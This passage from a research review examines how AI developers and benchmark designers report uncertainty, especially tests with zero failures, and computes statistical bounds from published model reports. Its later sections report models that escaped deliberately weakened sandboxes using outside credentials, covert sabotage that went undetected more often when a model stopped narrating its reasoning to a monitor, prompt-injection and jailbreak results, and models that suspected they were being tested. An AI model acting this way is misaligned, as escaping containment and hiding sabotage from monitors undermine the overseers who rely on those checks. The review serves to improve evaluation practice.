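Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, so their scope doesn't include classifiers that filter its output. They say much of the guidance, if adapted, would still apply to a model with such filters, and they ask reviewers whether to widen the scope. A developer that ran its safety test with a filter on therefore shouldn't enter "0 failures" in documentation for the model alone. It could test the model again without the filter, or state that the result applies to the model and filter together.

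### Uncertainty, elicitation and zero counts compared

The table compares the guidance from NIST, the International Network and Canada. All three sets of advice are voluntary.

| Guidance | Uncertainty | Elicitation | Count of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft, January 2026; automated benchmarks | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Performance optimisation; settings and limits on tokens, time and cost | No rule in the provisions that commenters quote |
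| International Network, July 2026; automated tests, mainly of capabilities | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Separate tuning and evaluation data; records of settings, safeguards and discarded attempts | No rule; interpretation of results is out of scope |
| ISED, undated; all kinds of evaluation | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | Type of use, model version, settings and prompts | No rule; the example has 83 correct answers out of 100 |

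## What published model reports disclose

Most guidance on reporting evaluations is voluntary, so readers depend on what developers choose to publish. Researchers who reviewed past reports found that developers usually give scores, sometimes intervals, but rarely the exact counts a reader needs to calculate a bound. None of these researchers counted how many reports give an upper bound after a test with no failures.

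### How three reports compare with STREAM

Reed and colleagues compared three 2025 reports with STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports were OpenAI's on o3 (16 April), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (22 May), and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). All three companies had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and their reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other developers had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table covering seven developers, lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

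For most tests, two analysts independently checked every applicable criterion and noted the passages that supported each judgement. The three researchers then discussed the ratings and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the scores. The table shows some of these scores, which count a criterion as met if the report met it fully or in part.

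| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench (biology research), its best result | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-proxy tests, its best results | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No single test in the table came close to meeting all 16, so each developer could have improved its report considerably by copying what the others already did.

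A high score doesn't guarantee that a reader can calculate a bound, because most of the criteria cover other matters, such as human baselines. The number of questions is one criterion that does matter for a bound. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could fill some gaps by taking such details from a benchmark's original paper. Readers who try the same might get the wrong number. For example, the o3 and Gemini reports both used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions differed slightly from those in the final version.

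Readers can learn about a private test only from the model report. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 includes a private test of bioweapons knowledge and gives its length, 33 questions. If a model answered none of them correctly, a reader could calculate an upper bound of 8.7% on its success rate for similar questions. But the report includes no example question, so the reader couldn't tell which questions count as similar.

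All three reports included a version of the VCT, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals. Labels matter because an unlabelled error bar could show either one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. Google DeepMind's report left out the human scores that the other two included, so readers could see how precise the result was but not how it compared with an expert's.

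These intervals also show little about how a developer would report a score of zero. On the VCT, o3 scored 59%, where the usual standard error works well. A developer could get full credit for reporting uncertainty on such a test using a method that would give "0% ± 0%" if the model never succeeded.

None of the three reports even partly met the criterion on elicitation techniques. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many developers give some basic information, but say readers may need more to judge whether a result is close to the model's true ability. They suggest that developers may hold back details that could help attackers or competitors.

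The reports also did not state what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. OpenAI uses what it calls "indicative thresholds" internally. Its earlier system card for GPT-4o was more open about one risk, persuasion. According to Samadi, OpenAI rated the model against thresholds it had registered in advance and reported that text crossed slightly from low to medium risk, while voice stayed low.

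### Meeting a criterion without adopting the standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after all three reports had come out, so the developers met some of its criteria without following it. A developer may give the number of questions because it has always done so, because a customer asked or because a law requires some documentation. Even a perfect score would show only that the information was in the report.

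An employee's proposal doesn't commit the company to following it either. Miller, who works at Anthropic, published his advice on standard errors in 2024, but the company's report on Claude 4 the following May gave no labelled intervals for the VCT.

Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from one short period may not represent the industry or even the companies that wrote them. Even if three reports drawn at random all failed to describe elicitation adequately, as many as 63% of all reports could still describe it adequately. But Reed and colleagues chose from companies at the forefront of openness rather than at random, so most other reports from that spring were probably no better. Later reports may well be better, since the researchers' overall impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

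The ratings also involve judgement. The Future of Life Institute's table lists Google DeepMind as comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with AI and human baselines, while Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts in its benchmark results. They published their reasons for each rating so that readers can check them, and they invite disagreement.

### Exact counts in nine older documents

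Kaur looked for something simpler than compliance with a full standard: an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. The review covered nine developer documents:

- OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4o
- Anthropic's reports on Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 4
- Google's reports on Gemini and Gemini 1.5
- Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Kaur found only one harm rate with both numbers across all nine documents. None of them described how the trials depended on each other, for example by giving the correlation between related prompts.

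The one exact pair is probably the Claude 2 result of four flagged prompts out of 328, which Kaur analyses elsewhere in the paper. If so, even the clearest disclosure in the set left out the number of harmful responses.

Kaur calls the review preliminary and says a separate work will develop the full audit. The paper doesn't give the total number of harm rates in the nine documents, so readers can't work out what share had exact counts. It also doesn't rate the documents individually. The newest document is the Claude 4 report from May 2025, which Reed and colleagues also examined and which came out more than a year before the paper.

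Kaur's requirement for an exact number of failures is also stricter than readers need for small tests. With no more than 1,000 trials, readers can work out the number of failures from the number of trials and a percentage to one decimal place. A rate of 1.2% in 328 trials must mean four failures. This no longer works in a larger test, since "0.1%" of 5,000 trials could be anything from three to seven failures. A report of "0.0% of 400" would fail Kaur's requirement, but a reader could still calculate the bound. The number of trials is more important to disclose, because nobody can work it out from "0%".

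The finding about dependence is more serious. Without the number of prompt families or a correlation, a reader can calculate only the bound for independent trials, which may be several times too low. But nine documents are a small sample. Even if Kaur had drawn them at random, finding none that described dependence would leave an upper bound of 28% on the share of all such documents that do. The evidence is weaker still because the nine come from only four companies, and documents from the same company tend to resemble each other.

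### How safety benchmarks report uncertainty

Developers often test their models on benchmarks that other researchers designed, so the way those researchers present results may influence what developers publish. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, mostly in a disclaimer, but that designers typically reported single figures without confidence intervals. They don't count the exceptions.

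When designers did more than add a disclaimer, they mostly tried to make grading more reliable. Some had several graders vote on each answer, and others measured how often human graders agreed. These methods help establish whether an answer is harmful, but they don't address the chance that a model's rare failures won't appear in a small test. A few designers repeated the whole evaluation or varied the prompts, which can reveal failures that a single run misses.

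Yu and colleagues also mention worst-case bounds derived from concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average can stray from its expected value. Such a bound never shrinks to zero, so it avoids the main fault of the usual standard error. It can be very loose, however. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the best known, gives this 95% upper bound for n independent trials:

upper bound = observed failure rate + √(ln(20) / 2n)

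For 0 failures in 520 trials, this formula gives a bound of 5.4%, about nine times the exact bound of 0.57%. The formula allows for the widest spread a pass-or-fail test can have, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%. A benchmark designer who used the exact bound instead would get a much tighter result from the same data.

Yu and colleagues also found that 186 of the benchmarks (89%) use fixed, predefined data and 143 (68%) test only single exchanges. When a model shows no failures on a benchmark with both features, the result bounds its failure rate in single exchanges similar to the test items, but not in long conversations or under attacks that adapt to its replies. Only 72 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they cover, so in most cases readers have to work out the bound's scope themselves.

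Even Yu and colleagues report some results without intervals in their own trial benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. In the category covering suicide attempts that cause injury, 12.5% of responses from GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.7% of those from Gemini 3.6 Flash fell below the "Good" standard. The paper's results table gives these rates without counts or intervals, although the researchers ran the test three times and put their materials in a public repository. Evaluators would need about 2,000 independent conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 percentage points.

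The grader adds further uncertainty. It agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled responses (presumably 23), which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 58% to 90%.

Another of their examples shows how reporting a low failure rate as zero can hide a possible cost. They estimate the yearly legal cost of copyright failures on a medium-sized platform at roughly $10,000, multiplying a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of requests that are attacks, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of requests a year and the average damages. If a test of 520 prompts found no failures, the same calculation would give $0 with the observed rate, but nearly as much as before with the upper bound of 0.57%.

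### "No evidence" in recent reports

Reports on AI models go out of date quickly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. The most visible low or zero results for recent models appear in executive summaries and outside coverage. Writers chose these results because they were striking, so they can't show how common uncertainty bounds are in model reports. Summaries also leave out counts that a full report may contain.

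The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". For jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get past a model's safeguards, Anthropic makes a verbal claim about its cyber safeguards instead of using error bars: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak."

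The sentence about jailbreaks reports a count of zero in words. To calculate a bound from it, a reader needs to know how many independent campaigns the attackers ran. If they ran 15 and none succeeded, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 18%. The reader also needs to know how often the attackers succeed against a model with a known weakness of this severity, because 15 weak campaigns could all miss such a weakness.

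Anthropic adds that it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. If attackers tested the model with the wider margin, their failure would be evidence only about that configuration. Anthropic would need to repeat the tests after narrowing the margin, since a jailbreak that the stricter classifiers blocked might then get through.

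The summary's claim about biological weapons relies on observed weaknesses rather than a low success rate. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 doesn't have "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to making novel weapons, because it still has several of the weaknesses that ruled out this rating for an earlier model. A binomial bound can't express the strength of this argument. To judge it, readers would need to know how often the weaknesses occurred and whether a skilled user could work around them.

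### Two figures from the Claude Fable 5 report

Some published rates are precise but have an unclear unit. Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy, summarised Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The summary highlights a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt-injection attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. The rate for an older model, Opus 4.8, was 2.09%.

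The 0.41% could be a share of scenarios or of attempts. If both models faced the same scenarios and the rates are shares of scenarios, the test would need at least 1,480 scenarios to produce both 0.41% and 2.09%, because the counts must be whole numbers. A share of attempts therefore seems more likely.

In that case, the average scenario had 0.82 successful attacks in its 200 attempts. Attackers could have got through in as few as 0.41% of scenarios, if every attempt in those scenarios worked, or as many as 82%, if no scenario had more than one success. A company that lets an agent read untrusted code needs to know where in that range the actual figure falls. Anthropic could settle the question by reporting the number of scenarios with at least one success.

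The summary also reports a test of covert sabotage. The share of sabotage that went undetected was 0% when a monitor could read the model's reasoning and 9.2% when the model stopped narrating its reasoning. Digital Applied doesn't give the number of runs for either result.

Readers can still infer a minimum number of runs from the decimal place. If 9.2% is a simple share of runs, there were at least 65, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 9.2%. If the monitored condition had as many runs, and they were independent, the upper bound on undetected sabotage is at most 4.5%. With 650 runs, it would be 0.46%. Readers shouldn't have to work out such a rough bound from a rounded percentage, especially for a safeguard meant to catch sabotage.

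Reporting two conditions is useful, though, because the 9.2% shows that the monitor's success depends on the model writing down what it is doing. A reader who saw only the 0% might think the monitor catches all sabotage.

### A low rate with an approximate denominator

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. A sandbox is an enclosed computer environment meant to stop a model from reaching outside systems, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one.

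Help Net Security gives the rates for five models without intervals. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals, assuming 1,800 independent scenarios for each model.

| Model | Scenarios with use of outside files or credentials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19.2% to 22.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36.8% to 41.3% |

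The drop from 39% to 3.1% across three versions of Mythos is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is well within sampling error. Sonnet 5.5's higher rate looks like a real difference if the scenarios are independent, but a design effect of about 2.4 would put it within sampling error too. A design effect of that size is plausible because evaluators often build sandbox scenarios from a few templates.

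Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so a low rate means the model usually left the task unfinished instead of breaking the rules. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a low rate in scenarios where escaping would bring no benefit. Sandboxes in ordinary use may offer fewer ways out or less reason to look for them, so the 3.1% isn't an estimate of how often the model will escape in practice.

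The models' awareness of testing weakens the result. Of Anthropic's recent models, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, were the most likely to voice suspicion that a task was a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. To show how much this matters, a developer could report separate escape rates for scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion and those in which it didn't. For example, if Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion in 600 scenarios and never escaped in them, those runs would be weak evidence of how it behaves when unobserved, and readers would want a separate interval for the other 1,200.

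The same article gives an exact number of trials for another test, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, or either 1,638 or 1,639 of them. For the sandbox test, it gives only "more than 1,800" trials. If the true number was below 1,900, there could have been from 55 to 59 escapes. This uncertainty barely affects the interval, but an exact count would let an outside researcher match each escape to a transcript.

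### Safeguards, settings and attempts

A result of zero failures is easy to misread when a developer sells one model in several forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology on Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions also describes one model in two configurations. An uncertainty bound calculated from a test of Fable with no failures therefore wouldn't apply to Mythos.

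For some of its tests, Anthropic discloses whether the model had its usual safeguards or safety training. The Opus 5.5 summary says that Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In that setup, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic also tested a version with reduced safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide its ability.

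According to Samadi, Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives prompt-injection results with and without safeguards and for different numbers of attempts. Readers can use these comparisons to judge how much protection would remain if an attacker kept trying or bypassed the safeguards.

The reasoning setting can also affect a result. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 originally listed "max" as the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, but a correction changed this to "high". More reasoning therefore doesn't always produce a better score. An evaluator who tests a dangerous skill only at the maximum setting could find no successes even if the model sometimes succeeds at a lower one.

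Outside researchers can't always reproduce such settings. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and that Anthropic tells programmers to leave out the temperature and related controls. An independent evaluator therefore can't test how temperature affects the failure rate, or turn off reasoning to read the probability of a harmful answer directly. Only Anthropic could run these tests, so its own reports matter more.

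xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) raises a similar question about configuration. It describes a model that people can use in two modes, one of which is single-agent, and sets out to measure malicious use and loss of control as well as several dangerous capabilities. Several agents working together might complete a task that one agent can't. A zero from the single-agent mode shouldn't support a claim about the other, so each result needs to specify the mode.

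Several outside groups tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's report has a section on METR's findings.

Independent testing reduces the risk that a developer designed a test its model would pass, but readers still need to know the number of tasks and attempts, just as they do for the developer's own tests. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic says external testing of the model's AI research skills "produced findings consistent with" its own view, which could be true of findings from three tasks or from 300.

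### Corrections and scattered documents

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes different evidence from showing that it lacks one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI can support this claim with examples of the model succeeding, even if it failed many other times. Anthropic's statement that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities is harder to support, because it depends on how many tasks the evaluators tried and how much effort they put into getting the model to succeed.

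Developers sometimes change results after publishing them. According to the changelog for Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, which shows that a configuration error can get into a leading developer's published report. A wrong score on a health test may look odd enough for someone to investigate, but a misconfigured test of a dangerous skill could produce a score of zero, which people may not question because they hoped for it. A positive control would catch many such errors before publication.

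Updates to alignment evaluations can make results hard to compare. A model that had no failures on an old version of a test and two on a new one has not necessarily become less safe, because the new version could be harder or have a stricter grader. Developers should state the test version with each failure count, and should combine results from two versions into a lower bound only if both versions measure the same thing.

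Google DeepMind's disclosures about a model may be spread across more than one document. Its *Model cards* describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews", and the company has published findings on severe risks separately, as in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That report covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Separate documents can keep a model card short, but they make a claim harder to assess if it appears in one document and the number of trials appears in the other.

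Google DeepMind's list of model cards has a single column for the date each card was published or updated. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is marked as updated on 13 October 2026. If a card changes after someone cites "0 failures" from it, the cited result may no longer be there. A dated changelog like OpenAI's lets readers check whether the count, the test or the model has changed since.
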